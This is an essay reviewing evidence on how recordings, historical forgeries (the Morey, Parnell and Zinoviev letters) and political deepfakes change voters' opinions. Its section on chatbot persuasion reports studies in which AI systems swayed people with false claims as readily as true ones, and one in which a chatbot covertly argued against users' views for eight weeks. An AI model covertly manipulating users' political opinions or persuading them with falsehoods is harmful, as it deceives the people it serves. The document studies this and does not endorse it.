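The recording of the governor multiplied everyone's odds of his guilt by eight, which raised a loyalist's estimate from 5 percent to 30. Suppose a year of hostile broadcasts had first raised her estimate from 5 percent to 15. She would still have thought him very likely honest, and a pollster would have concluded that the broadcasts had achieved little. But the recording would then have raised her estimate to 59 percent instead of 30, so broadcasts that moved her by only ten points on their own would have made a difference of 29 points once the recording came out.

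Pro-governor broadcasts can do the reverse. If they convince the loyalist that the governor's enemies routinely fake recordings, the tape will hardly change her mind. Historians who overlook the broadcasts might later wrongly cite the case as proof that evidence doesn't matter.

Some findings on partisan media fit this argument. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox also helped Republican candidates for the Senate, although it barely covered most of their races, so it seems to have changed general political loyalties rather than opinions of one candidate. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead for a month in 2020. The viewers learned about events that Fox had played down, and became more likely to agree that if Trump did something wrong, Fox would not discuss it.

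No one has yet tested this argument directly. Researchers would need to randomly assign who is exposed to a campaign, wait for a real disclosure, and compare its effect on the two groups. Until someone does, any estimate of how much a campaign changes the effect of a disclosure is a guess. The decay that Kalla and Broockman found also limits what a short campaign could achieve, since an effect that disappears within weeks can't shape the response to a scandal a year later. This limit doesn't apply to a television channel that people watch every evening, because each broadcast renews the effect.

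### Radio in Nazi Germany

The clearest evidence that the political climate can change a message's effect comes from Germany in the 1930s. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used the location and power of transmitters, and the hills between them and each area, to calculate how well the area could receive radio. They could then compare otherwise similar places with good and bad reception.

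"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" showed that the effect of radio depended on who controlled it. From the late 1920s the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis off the air, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio was helping the party.

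Adena and colleagues then studied antisemitism, which they measured by deportations of Jews and by letters in which ordinary Germans denounced people to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic newspaper. To estimate how antisemitic each place had been beforehand, they used older records, including those of medieval massacres of Jews and votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War. Better radio reception was associated with more deportations and denunciations in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, and with fewer where it had been weak.

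In terms of the equation −*aE* + *bC*, the climate reversed the direction of the message's effect rather than simply adding to it or weakening it. By contrast, none of Coppock's 23 survey experiments found a message that pushed one group the opposite way. The kind of message may explain the difference. His experiments mostly gave people arguments about policy, while Nazi radio told listeners to hate their neighbours, and those who found that repellent may have recoiled from the regime.

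Radio reception depended largely on geography, but a town's history of antisemitism did not, and towns with medieval massacres may have differed from others in ways that also changed how they responded to radio. Deportations reflect the zeal of local officials as well as the opinions of listeners. Even so, the same broadcasts went out to both kinds of town, so comparing them is a much better test than comparing different scandals in different countries.

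### Persuasion by chatbot

Conversation with an AI system can change opinions much more than advertising does, at least for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. Champion debaters moved it by 8.3 points after hours of paid preparation, and professional canvassers by 6.9.

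The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people's opinions shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

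When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

People's opinions of candidates are harder to change than their opinions of policies. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes an experiment before the 2024 election in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was still around four times the effect of the average advertisement in earlier elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found chatbots more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 respondents.

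All these participants had agreed to talk, but voters usually don't. Before a 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters with an offer to chat to its AI assistant. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that just over 10,000 replied, or 0.9 percent. If every one of those conversations had moved the voter by 3.9 points, the average change across everybody the group texted would have been

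0.009 × 3.9 ≈ 0.04 points.

Other campaigns may do better. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) quotes a partner in a texting firm who said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more messages. Even by his figures, at most one person in fifty exchanges that many.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-made advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and because it concerns advertisements made with AI, not conversations with it. His point about attention is stronger, and the low reply rates support it.

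A chatbot that people already use every day could try to persuade them without first having to get their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether this kind of persuasion works on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

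The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the topic, so the comparison doesn't show that hidden arguments are weaker than open ones of the same length. But any company or government that tried this would face the same obstacle, which is why Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger. Even a one-point effect can matter if the audience is large enough. Fox News moved the vote by about half a point in the towns that had it in 2000, and more than a billion people now use chatbots. A one-point shift in opinion on one economic policy would move the vote by far less than a point, but a company that slanted its answers on many subjects for years would be running a much longer campaign than anyone has tested.

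## Forged documents before AI

People forged political documents long before software could imitate a politician's voice or face. Three of the best-known forgeries appeared in the United States in 1880 and in Britain in 1887 and 1924. Each fooled many people, at least for a while. Whether any of them changed who held power is harder to determine, but the election returns rule out some possibilities.

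### The Morey letter

On 21 October 1880, twelve days before the US presidential election, a small New York newspaper called *Truth* published a letter that the Republican candidate, James Garfield, had supposedly written in January to an H. L. Morey of the Employers Union in Lynn, Massachusetts. The writer defended companies' right to "buy labor where they can get it cheapest" and wanted the treaty that let Chinese workers into the country to stay in force for as long as manufacturers needed them. Garfield and both parties had publicly promised to restrict Chinese immigration, so the letter, if genuine, would have shown that he was lying.

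*Truth* claimed that a prominent Democrat friendly with Garfield had recognised his handwriting. According to the National Park Service's *An 1880 “October Surprise”*, Democrats printed half a million copies and sent thousands to every town in California, where Chinese labour was the main issue of the campaign.

Garfield made things worse by hesitating. The historian Andrew Gyory writes in History News Network's *The Phony Document that Almost Cost a President His Election* that Garfield privately called the letter a forgery but wasn't certain he hadn't written it. He sent his secretary to Washington to search his files, and denounced the letter publicly only after seeing a facsimile. A Swann Galleries auction catalogue quotes him calling the letter "the work of some clumsy villain, who cannot spell, nor write English". On 26 October newspapers across the country printed his handwritten denial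 beside the forgery so readers could compare the two. Detectives in Lynn found no Employers Union and no trace of Morey. Republicans sent a special train loaded with copies of the denial to California.

Garfield won the presidency by 214 electoral votes to 155, although he led the popular vote by fewer than 2,000 votes out of nine million. He lost Nevada and five of California's six electors to the Democrat, Winfield Scott Hancock. The National Park Service concludes that the letter certainly harmed his campaign, especially on the West Coast.

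The forged Morey letter may have cost Garfield California in 1880, but the margin was so small that many other things could also have decided the result. Hancock carried the state by roughly 150 votes out of 164,000, so changing fewer than 100 people's minds would have been enough. Californians voted for electors by name, and one Democratic candidate for elector, David Terry, had killed a US senator in a duel 21 years earlier. He ran slightly behind the other Democrats and lost his place to a Republican.

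Nevada is a weaker case, because Hancock won there by nearly five points. A dispatch sent from San Francisco that November, preserved in Papers Past's *America*, blamed the letter for the loss of three Northern states. Outside the old slave states, Hancock carried only California, Nevada and New Jersey, and New Jersey had voted Democratic by a larger margin in 1876.

Comparison with the previous election gives some support to the claim that the letter affected the vote. Between 1876 and 1880 the national margin moved about three points towards the Republicans, while California's moved about two points away from them. But Californians had other reasons to turn against the party. In 1879 a Republican president, Rutherford Hayes, had vetoed a bill to limit the number of Chinese passengers on each ship. Later that year Californians voted against Chinese immigration by more than 150,000 to fewer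 than 1,000. The returns are not enough to separate the effect of the October forgery from that of the veto the year before.

Garfield could have lost the presidency only if the letter had also lost him New York, whose 35 electors would have made Hancock president. Democrats had flooded New York City with copies, but Garfield carried the state by about 21,000 votes, or two percentage points, four years after the Republicans had lost it by three.

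### Parnell, falsely and truly accused

Charles Stewart Parnell led the Irish Parliamentary Party, which wanted Home Rule, an Irish parliament for domestic affairs. In May 1882 assassins in Phoenix Park, Dublin, stabbed to death Lord Frederick Cavendish, the new British minister for Ireland, and his senior official, Thomas Burke. Parnell condemned the murders. On 18 April 1887 *The Times* of London printed a facsimile of a letter with his signature, in which he appeared to apologise for condemning the murders and to write that Burke "got no more than his deserts". MPs were due to vote that night on a severe bill against unrest in Ireland.

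Richard Pigott, a Dublin journalist who needed money, had forged the letter and several others. Many opponents of Home Rule already thought its leaders were in league with murderers, and they trusted *The Times*. Parnell told the House of Commons the same night that the letter was a forgery, but he did not immediately sue, and his enemies took the delay as a sign of guilt.

Britain held no general election until 1892, so the only election results from the period when many people still believed the letter are from by-elections, which fill single vacant seats. The Liberals, who supported Home Rule under William Gladstone, gained Spalding, Coventry and Northwich in the summer of 1887. Voters in these English seats were not choosing whether to keep Parnell, and some may have disliked the government's Irish bill. Still, if the forgery had badly damaged the cause of Home Rule, the Liberals should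 have found these seats harder to win.

In 1888 the government appointed three judges to investigate the newspaper's charges. The following February, Parnell's barrister, Charles Russell, asked Pigott to write some words in court. Pigott misspelled "hesitancy" as "hesitency", a mistake that also appeared in one of the forged letters. He fled to Madrid and shot himself. *The Times* withdrew the letters and later paid Parnell £5,000 in damages. The forgery had left him more popular in Britain than before, and Liberal MPs rose to cheer him in the Commons. The judges concluded that some Irish MPs had encouraged the intimidation of people who defied the party's land campaign, but they cleared Parnell of writing the letters.

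A true accusation ruined Parnell. For years he had lived with Katharine O'Shea, the wife of a former MP from his own party, and had fathered three of her children. Many politicians knew or suspected this. In November 1890 her husband, William O'Shea, won a divorce over her adultery with Parnell, who offered no defence. Some of Parnell's colleagues had expected him to clear his name, as he had with the letters, and he had encouraged them to think so.

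Parnell's MPs re-elected him as leader eight days after the verdict. Then Gladstone published a letter warning that his own leadership of the Liberals would become "almost a nullity" if Parnell stayed. Many Liberals were devout Protestants who would not work with an adulterer, and the Irish party could not win Home Rule without them. Within two weeks, 45 of Parnell's MPs had broken with him and fewer than 30 remained. Ireland's Catholic bishops condemned him too. His candidates lost three Irish by-elections in a row, the first, in North Kilkenny, by nearly two to one. Parnell died in October 1891. At the general election the next year, his opponents within the Irish movement won about 70 seats and his supporters won nine.

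The forged letters made Parnell appear to approve of murder, which is much worse than adultery, so they had the higher *c* in the rule that a supporter defects when *p* × *c* exceeds *D*. But *p* collapsed once Pigott had testified, while nobody could dispute the divorce, which supports the view that evidence matters. The order of events in 1890 supports the view that the climate decides, because Parnell's MPs kept him when they knew the verdict and abandoned him when they learned how much keeping him would harm them. The verdict was necessary for his fall, since Gladstone had tolerated years of gossip, but not sufficient.

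The two accusations differed in too many other ways to show how much it mattered that only the second was true. The first was about politics and came from a hostile newspaper, while the second was about Parnell's private life and a court confirmed it. If there had been a general election in 1888, before Pigott testified, the forgery might have done far more harm.

### The Zinoviev letter

British voters went to the polls before anyone could establish whether the Zinoviev letter was genuine. In January 1924 Ramsay MacDonald had formed Britain's first Labour government, which depended on Liberal votes. He recognised the Soviet Union and negotiated treaties with it, one of which raised the prospect of a loan. On 8 October the Conservatives and Liberals brought down his government over its decision to drop the prosecution of a Communist newspaper editor.

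British intelligence received the letter the same day, according to the official study by Gill Bennett, then the Foreign Office's chief historian (FCDO Historians' *A most extraordinary and mysterious business*). The supposed author was Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Communist International, the Soviet organisation that directed Communist parties abroad. In it, he appeared to urge British Communists to campaign for the treaties and prepare for an armed uprising.

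The *Daily Mail* published the letter on 25 October, four days before the election, under a headline about a "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". The *Mail* sold nearly two million copies a day, and its editor had shared the letter with rival newspapers the day before, as the Conservative peer and historian Alistair Lexden (2024) recounts. The Foreign Office then released the protest note it had sent to the Soviet representative in London. Its release made the letter look authentic and embarrassed MacDonald, who was both prime minister and foreign secretary. He was campaigning in Wales and did not respond publicly until 27 October.

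PoliticsHome reports that Zinoviev denied writing the letter and that the Soviet representative called it "an impudent forgery". British voters could not compare handwriting, as Americans had in 1880, because British intelligence had received only an English text and did not obtain a Russian version until December. Bennett concluded that the letter was probably a forgery, but nobody has proved who wrote it. She found that the *Mail* could have obtained a copy in several ways. She also thought a political motive more plausible for Desmond Morton and Joseph Ball, intelligence officers with close ties to the Conservatives, than for the Foreign Office official who signed the protest. The Independent's *The truth about Churchill's spy chief and the Zinoviev Letter* reports her later finding that Morton was the first to receive the letter.

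Many Labour supporters believed that the letter had cost them the election. The returns look like this.

| Party | Share, 1923 | Share, 1924 | Seats, 1923 | Seats, 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 38.0% | 46.8% | 258 | 412 |
| Labour | 30.7% | 33.3% | 191 | 151 |
| Liberal | 29.7% | 17.8% | 158 | 40 |

Labour won about a million more votes in 1924 than in 1923. In the encyclopedia entry *Zinoviev Letter*, Baron cites this increase in arguing that the letter did not cause the party's defeat. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Labour also put up 87 more candidates. Its candidates increased by a fifth and its votes by just under a quarter, so its average candidate did only slightly better than before, although turnout rose from 71 to 77 percent. Labour could have lost votes because of the letter even though its total went up.

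The number of seats is a better argument. The Conservatives took 55 seats from Labour. Suppose they owed every one of them to the letter. Without it they would still have had

412 − 55 = 357

seats, well above the 308 they needed for a majority. To deny them that majority, the letter would also have to account for at least 50 of the 106 seats they took from the Liberals. And even a hung parliament might not have saved MacDonald, since the Liberals had just helped to remove him.

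Other problems can explain much of the Liberals' collapse. They were short of money and contested only 339 of the 615 seats, so many of their former supporters had to choose between the other two parties. The Conservatives had become easier to choose because they had dropped the tariff policy that drove free-traders away in 1923. Some Liberals were also angry with their own party for putting Labour into office. The letter may have persuaded more of these voters to back the Conservatives, which is the most plausible way it could have changed many seats. No poll measured how many voters changed their minds in the last four days of the campaign.

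In *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* (Engelsberg Ideas), Bennett accepts that the letter damaged and humiliated Labour but thinks the Conservatives "were always going to win". MacDonald did not blame it for his defeat. The letter may have made the Conservative landslide bigger, but given the electoral arithmetic, it is very unlikely to have decided who governed.

The letter's effect is also hard to separate from the campaign around it. *Bolshevik bogies*, an article on the red scares of the period, describes how the Conservatives had linked Labour with Russian communism since 1919. The party distributed 36 million leaflets in the 1924 campaign, many of them claiming that socialism would destroy religion and family life. Its candidates had used the same attacks successfully in by-elections earlier that year. Voters who had heard Labour linked with communism for five years needed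 little proof that Moscow was plotting with the British left. This also suggests that many of them had probably decided to vote Conservative before they saw the letter.

### Why people believed the forgeries

The forgers all exploited an existing fear, whether of Chinese labour, Irish violence or communist revolution. Each document confirmed what its intended readers already suspected, which made it easier to believe but also left fewer voters to win over. Newspapers printed the forgeries without establishing where they came from. *The Times* paid for Pigott's letters and convinced itself that the handwriting was Parnell's.

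The two election forgeries also came out late in the campaign, as Gratton and colleagues' theory of false accusations predicts. Garfield had barely enough time to reply in the twelve days before the vote, and MacDonald's four days were too few.

A genuine document released at the right time can exploit voters' fears just as well as a forgery. In 1888 a California Republican, pretending to be an English-born voter named Charles Murchison, wrote to the British ambassador in Washington for advice on the presidential election. The ambassador replied that President Grover Cleveland would be the friendlier choice for Britain. Republicans published the reply about two weeks before the vote to turn Irish Americans against Cleveland, who lost New York by about one point and with it the presidency. Many people blamed the letter, but as with Garfield's loss of California, the margin was so narrow that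 many other causes could explain the defeat.

Three famous forgeries, like a handful of famous resignations, can't show how often such evidence changes political outcomes. Some of the most successful forgeries may be unknown, because an undetected forgery would still be in the archives as a genuine document.

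## What experiments show about political deepfakes

Researchers can test the effects of fake videos in survey experiments, whereas historians can't measure how many votes the Zinoviev letter changed. Most of these experiments use *deepfakes*, realistic AI-made video, audio or images of something that did not happen. Some also use *cheapfakes*, misleading media made with ordinary editing, such as cutting, slowing or relabelling genuine footage.

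Researchers have asked whether people believe a political deepfake, whether it lowers their opinion of the person it shows, and whether it does more harm than the same lie in text or in a cheapfake. A viewer may think a clip is probably fake and still like the politician less after watching it.

### A fake Elizabeth Warren

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested all three questions on 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year, to perform several invented scandals. The scandals were written to sound like remarks a politician lets slip near a live microphone, and the researchers used AI to make the impersonator look like Warren.

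Participants scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also included the deepfake. Others included the same scandal as audio or text, a comedy sketch with an open impersonation, a real attack ad, or nothing extra. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 42 percent of those shown the deepfake believed it, compared with 44 percent for the audio and 42 percent for the text.

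The deepfake can't account for all of the belief in these figures. Nieman Lab quotes an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different numbers, in which 47 percent believed the deepfake and 30 percent believed the comedy sketch. Many participants may have answered carelessly, or assumed that a sketch about a scandal must be based on a real one.

The earlier version also shows how participants rated Warren on a scale from 0 to 100. The deepfake lowered her rating by 4.5 points compared with no fake at all. It lowered it by 2.9 points more than the text did, which falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and Barari and colleagues treat the two as equally harmful. But these estimates imply that the text lowered her rating by only about

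4.5 − 2.9 = 1.6 points,

so the video may have done nearly three times as much damage. The data are compatible with anything from no extra damage to about six extra points. The experiment is good evidence that people did not find video more believable than text, but much weaker evidence that video was no more harmful.

### Telling real clips from fake ones

The same participants then watched eight news videos and tried to pick out the deepfakes. Their success depended heavily on what the fakes showed. 21 percent spotted the deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent spotted the one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation.

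Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting fakes, but they disagreed about genuine clips. In one, Barack Obama, unaware that his microphone was on, hinted to Russia's president that he could be more flexible after his re-election. Half of Republicans thought the clip was real, compared with only 20 percent of Democrats. In another, Trump urged Americans to be careful about COVID-19, and 81 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats thought it was real. People were more likely to doubt a real video if it embarrassed their own party or flattered the other, which makes it easier for guilty politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

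Christopher Lucas told Washington University in St. Louis that partisan motivated reasoning explains this pattern, although different prior beliefs about Obama and Trump could also produce it.

An absurd fake may fool hardly anyone. In 2018 the comedian Jordan Peele and the website BuzzFeed made a deepfake of Obama insulting Trump, and revealed halfway through the video that it was fake. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment in which some people saw the whole video and others saw versions without the reveal. The cut versions were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had said the words.

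People are bad at spotting deepfakes when the material is less outlandish. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6 percent of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Video can also give viewers clues to a fake that text can't, such as a stiff mouth or an odd voice. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh and colleagues found that people judged whether political speeches were real more accurately when they could see and hear them than when they had only a transcript. Participants did worse when the voice came from speech software instead of an actor, so this advantage should shrink as the software improves.

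A study from Utah Valley University suggests that it has already shrunk. Researchers there filmed two colleagues reading the same script about an invented ballot measure (TechBuzz News, 2026). They then used cheap software on an old student laptop to give one the other's face and voice. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote, showed each a real or fake video for or against the measure, and asked again. Nearly 60 percent of those who watched a deepfake called it real, and 16 percent called it fake. TechBuzz News reports this as an "84% chance you would believe it", which wrongly counts everyone who was unsure as fooled.

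In the study, deepfakes changed voting intentions about as much as real videos did. This is less worrying than it sounds, because strangers made the same argument in both, and viewers had no reason to care which stranger was speaking. The study shows that a small team can now make a convincing video of an ordinary person talking, but not that a fake confession from a well-known politician would persuade people who have watched him for years.

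### Damage without belief

A fake can hurt a politician even if most viewers doubt it. The best evidence comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people three times within a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026). Some participants saw a genuine political speech. Others saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the US House, sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, or one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, attacked immigrants.

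Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but they still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching them. Ratings fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma could hardly rate them lower.

That result can be reconciled with the evidence that supporters forgive their own side, because an ordinary scandal doesn't change *D*, a supporter's preference for her own party's candidate. These fakes did affect *D*, because a Democrat who half-believes that Pelosi sided with the rioters has less reason to prefer her to a Republican.

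The harm may still have come from belief. Suppose only one viewer in five believed the clip, and each of them lowered the politician's rating by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average rating would fall by

0.2 × 20 = 4 points,

although four-fifths of the audience saw through the fake. The alternative is that the words stick in people's minds even after they have dismissed the source.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, looked for signs of the second process. In the spring of 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All four used an interview in which she talked about Christianity in Europe. One had an accurate caption. The other three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, and two of those also altered the video. One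 of the altered videos, a cheapfake, added genuine audio from other interviews, including the words "Christian refugees are welcome". In the other, a deepfake, a voice imitator made the claim explicitly, and a phone app matched von der Leyen's lips to the recording.

Participants gave these average answers on seven-point scales.

| Version | Belief that she prefers Christian refugees | Her integrity |
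|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

Participants rated the deepfake the least credible of the four, about a point below the genuine post, yet both the deepfake and the cheapfake made them more likely to accept the false claim. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that credibility ratings explained the videos' effect on belief. But the researchers measured the false belief with a single question that closely resembled an earlier one about what the video said, so some participants may have been repeating what they had heard rather than reporting what they believed.

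Outrageous fakes may hurt politicians more than plausible ones. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber, 2024), an experiment on 1,187 people in the US and the Netherlands, found that people were more likely to believe a deepfake of a prominent Democrat if its content was plausible, but thought worse of the politician if it was implausible. Lucas had expected fakes to lose their power to cause a scandal as they became more sensational. Under the defection rule, that needn't follow. If viewers give a mild fake a *p* of 0.6 and its offence has a *c* of 2, the product is 1.2. An outrageous fake with a *p* of only 0.2 but a *c* of 10 has a product of 2.

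An Irish experiment found that deepfakes damaged one politician but not another. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could. They then showed 443 people his invented stories about Simon Harris, a leading member of the government, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader.

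Of those who read a fake story as text, 6 percent falsely remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for homemade audio or video and 25 percent for a better video made with a paid service. The better video reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23 percent, and audio alone reduced it by 31 percent, but no version affected voting intentions for McDonald. The groups were small because the study used two stories and several formats, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. Most participants identified the fake stories when the researchers asked them to, although a third wrongly called a true story fake.

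### Fake video against text and cheapfakes

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as genuine video or as a written transcript. People who watched the video were more likely to believe that the speaker had said the words, but their attitudes changed only slightly more than those of people who read the transcript. If forged videos worked the same way, they would mainly help a liar convince people that an event took place.

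Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found a much bigger advantage for video over text. She tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people, using an invented politician who had done nothing wrong. The fake videos worsened people's attitudes and feelings towards him and made them less willing to vote for him. The text versions did no substantial damage.

Dan's data are closer to those of Barari and colleagues than the conclusions are. Video hurt the politician in both experiments, and the text in the Warren experiment probably did too little harm to distinguish from none. The disagreement is mainly about whether the gap between video and text was large enough to rule out chance. Dan's experiment is better evidence on that point because it covered three kinds of scandal, although its target had no existing reputation to protect him.

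Video does not always make a false claim more credible. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims about a missing airliner or the war in Ukraine, as text, AI-made pictures or genuine videos with misleading descriptions. The videos were more credible than text for the Ukraine claims but not for the airliner claims, and the AI pictures had no general advantage.

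There is little sign that AI makes a fake video more damaging than ordinary editing does. Dan found that deepfakes and cheapfakes did similar damage. In the Austrian experiment, only the deepfake lowered von der Leyen's integrity rating by a statistically significant amount, but her ratings after the deepfake and the cheapfake differed by just 0.21 points, which was not significant. Seeing and hearing the politician seems to matter more than the technique used to make the clip.

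These comparisons leave out AI's main advantage, which is that a forger can make a politician appear to confess to anything without having to search for suitable footage. Weikmann and colleagues could make their cheapfake only because von der Leyen had once said something close to the words they needed.

### Why the results conflict

Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and found no clear evidence that deepfakes are uniquely persuasive. Many of the experiments did not compare deepfakes with a text version, so they could not have shown such an effect. The main experiments on whether deepfakes damage politicians also differ in other ways.

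| Experiment | Date of the fakes | Target | Effect on the target | Against text or a cheapfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | 2020 | Elizabeth Warren | Small fall in ratings | Not reliably worse than text |
| Hameleers and colleagues | 2021 | Nancy Pelosi, Sybrand Buma | Fall in ratings, mostly gone within a week | No comparison |
| Weikmann and colleagues | 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen | Small fall in integrity rating | Not reliably worse than a cheapfake |
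| Dan | Probably before 2025 | Invented politician | Substantial damage | Worse than text, no worse than a cheapfake |
| Murphy and colleagues | Probably before 2025 | Simon Harris, Mary Lou McDonald | Fewer willing to vote for Harris only | Not consistently worse than text |

The first problem with applying these results now is that researchers made most or all of the clips before 2025, often with human voice imitators and software that left visible flaws. Today's tools produce better fakes, which more people would probably believe. It is less certain how much more damage they would do, since the older clips did harm despite low credibility. The Utah experiment used recent fakes, but it involved no scandal and no politician.

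Fame probably protects a politician from deepfakes. Viewers know almost nothing about an invented candidate except what the fake shows, but they had years of other impressions of Warren. Those impressions should weaken a fake's effect, as extra facts weakened the effect of accusations in Funck and McCabe's experiment. Deepfakes should therefore be most dangerous to little-known candidates in local races, although no one has tested the same fake on a famous politician and an obscure one. Fame can't explain why the Irish results for Harris and McDonald differed, because both were well known. The story about Harris may have been more believable or more offensive, or one of the two results may be a fluke.

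A deepfake's effect may also depend on the country. *False failures, real distrust* reports that a deepfake of an infrastructure failure raised distrust of the government among Americans, from 3.19 to 3.48 on the researchers' scale, but not among Singaporeans, who distrusted their government less to begin with. The difference between the two effects would fit the idea that a fake needs a receptive climate, but with about 300 people in each country, it could easily be due to chance.

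In *Unmasking political deception*, Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025) showed 261 people either real campaign speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump or deepfakes of them. In some of the fakes, Biden delivered Obama's "Yes We Can" speech and Trump the Gettysburg Address. Participants rated the real and fake speeches as about equally authentic, but their political leanings strongly predicted their ratings, especially of Trump. The ratings partly measured whether participants liked the speaker, because they covered things like whether he seemed trustworthy and understood ordinary people.

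Almost all these experiments showed people the fake, so, like survey experiments on corruption, they probably overstate its effect on a real electorate. Barari and colleagues came closer to ordinary life by placing the clip in a feed, but their participants were still taking a survey and had no friends or news reports to tell them the clip was false.

Most researchers also measured opinions immediately, when the effect is likely to be largest. Hameleers and colleagues measured them again later and found that most of the damage disappeared within the week. The damage grew among Americans who saw the clip twice, so a campaign that kept repeating a fake might have more effect than the experiment suggests. A forger could also release the fake a day or two before the vote, leaving little time for the effect to fade.

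### Warnings and fact-checks

A label on a deepfake reduces its effect but does not remove it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments run between 2022 and 2024. In the second, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, of an invented local official named John Carter. Some saw an actor playing Carter admit taking a bribe, and others saw a deepfake of the admission with a different man's face. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

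Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The average was −0.29 in the control group and 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning. For those who first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", it was 0.62. The warning therefore removed

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 + 0.29) ≈ 0.63,

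or a little under two-thirds of the effect.

People who did not believe the warning accounted for only some of the remaining effect. In each experiment, about half of those who read a warning and agreed the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. Strictly, a video known to be fake has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change their opinion.

The result may exaggerate the problem. Carter existed only inside the experiment, and the confession was nearly all that participants knew about him. They may have judged him as they would a film character, who is guilty even though viewers know the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A real politician has a life outside the video and can produce evidence that he was somewhere else.

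A general warning that deepfakes exist worked about as well as the specific one, lowering the guilt rating for the deepfake to 0.73 without making people more likely to call the video fake. But it also lowered the rating for the genuine confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings because they lead people to distrust real evidence as well.

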